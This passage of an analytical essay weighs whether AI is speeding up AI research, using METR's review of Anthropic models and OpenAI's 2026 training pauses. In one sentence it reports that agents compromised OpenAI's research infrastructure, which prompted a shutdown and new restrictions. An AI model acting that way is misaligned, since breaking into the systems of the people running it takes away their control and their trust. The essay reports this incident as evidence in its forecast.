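A year is a short time to establish that. In the earlier example of a one-time doubling of research effort, software quality grows on average 1.7 times as fast as before during the first year and 1.2 times as fast during the second. If half of overall progress comes from training compute, as in Cotra's argument, overall progress is 1.4 times as fast in the first year, the same figure METR got when it included all developers.

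Ruling out a fading gain requires knowing how fast progress was at the end of the year. METR could examine three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. It also saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further. Both count against a one-time gain, and the case would be much weaker without these models. In May 2026, Todd judged from the evidence then available, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic might be driving an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

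The training pauses of 2026 have the opposite effect. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Such a pause slows progress whether feedback is strong or weak, so a disappointing result soon afterwards would be weak evidence about the strength of feedback.

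But two weeks are only 4 percent of a year. At 14 points a year, losing all progress in those weeks would reduce the year's gain on the Epoch index by about half a point, far too little to hide a doubling of the annual pace. OpenAI also kept most of its chips busy. After it placed new restrictions on its Astra model on 7 August, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by a further 59 percent within a week. Researchers ran other models instead, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline, according to OpenAI.

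The longer-lasting effects are harder to estimate. Work on weaker models may contribute less to frontier progress, and stricter security can slow every later experiment. OpenAI announced another pause in late September, with no fixed end date. A forecaster who blames a pause for a missed prediction should therefore say how many weeks of frontier training the company lost. If the forecast is off by six months and the company lost six weeks, something else must account for most of the error.

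### Explanations that still fit the record

The evidence strongly suggests that AI contributes something to the pace of AI research. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, found faster progress without faster growth in training compute, and judged that AI was now the main cause. Anthropic's staff and OpenAI's researchers also value AI highly. The speed-up from AI at Anthropic seems most likely to be between 1.2-fold and 2-fold, but the middle of that range is not a measurement.

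A faulty measure could still explain part of the acceleration. Anthropic's index favours tasks whose answers a program can check, and METR says this could have caused an overestimate of the speed-up. METR also says an underestimate is possible, since the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Testing Anthropic's newest models on open-ended research would help decide between these possibilities.

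An explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing, so a lasting doubling would not be enough. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further progress within twelve months, but it isn't very confident in this finding because its view of several bottlenecks changed as it learned more. It also sees a substantial risk of faster acceleration. METR's estimate is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' calculation that the feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining, because Anthropic's pace still depends partly on growing staff and compute.

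The record is also consistent with feedback that is real but too weak to cause an explosion. Under the standard equation, even keeping software growth at twice its old rate requires AI's contribution to research effort to grow every year as fast as the contribution of staff and chips. If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would slow towards its old pace. By October 2027, Anthropic's second year of faster progress should therefore be more informative than its first. If Anthropic's inputs grew no faster than before, a pace well below twice the old one would favour a one-time gain or weak feedback, while a pace well above the first year's would favour an explosion.
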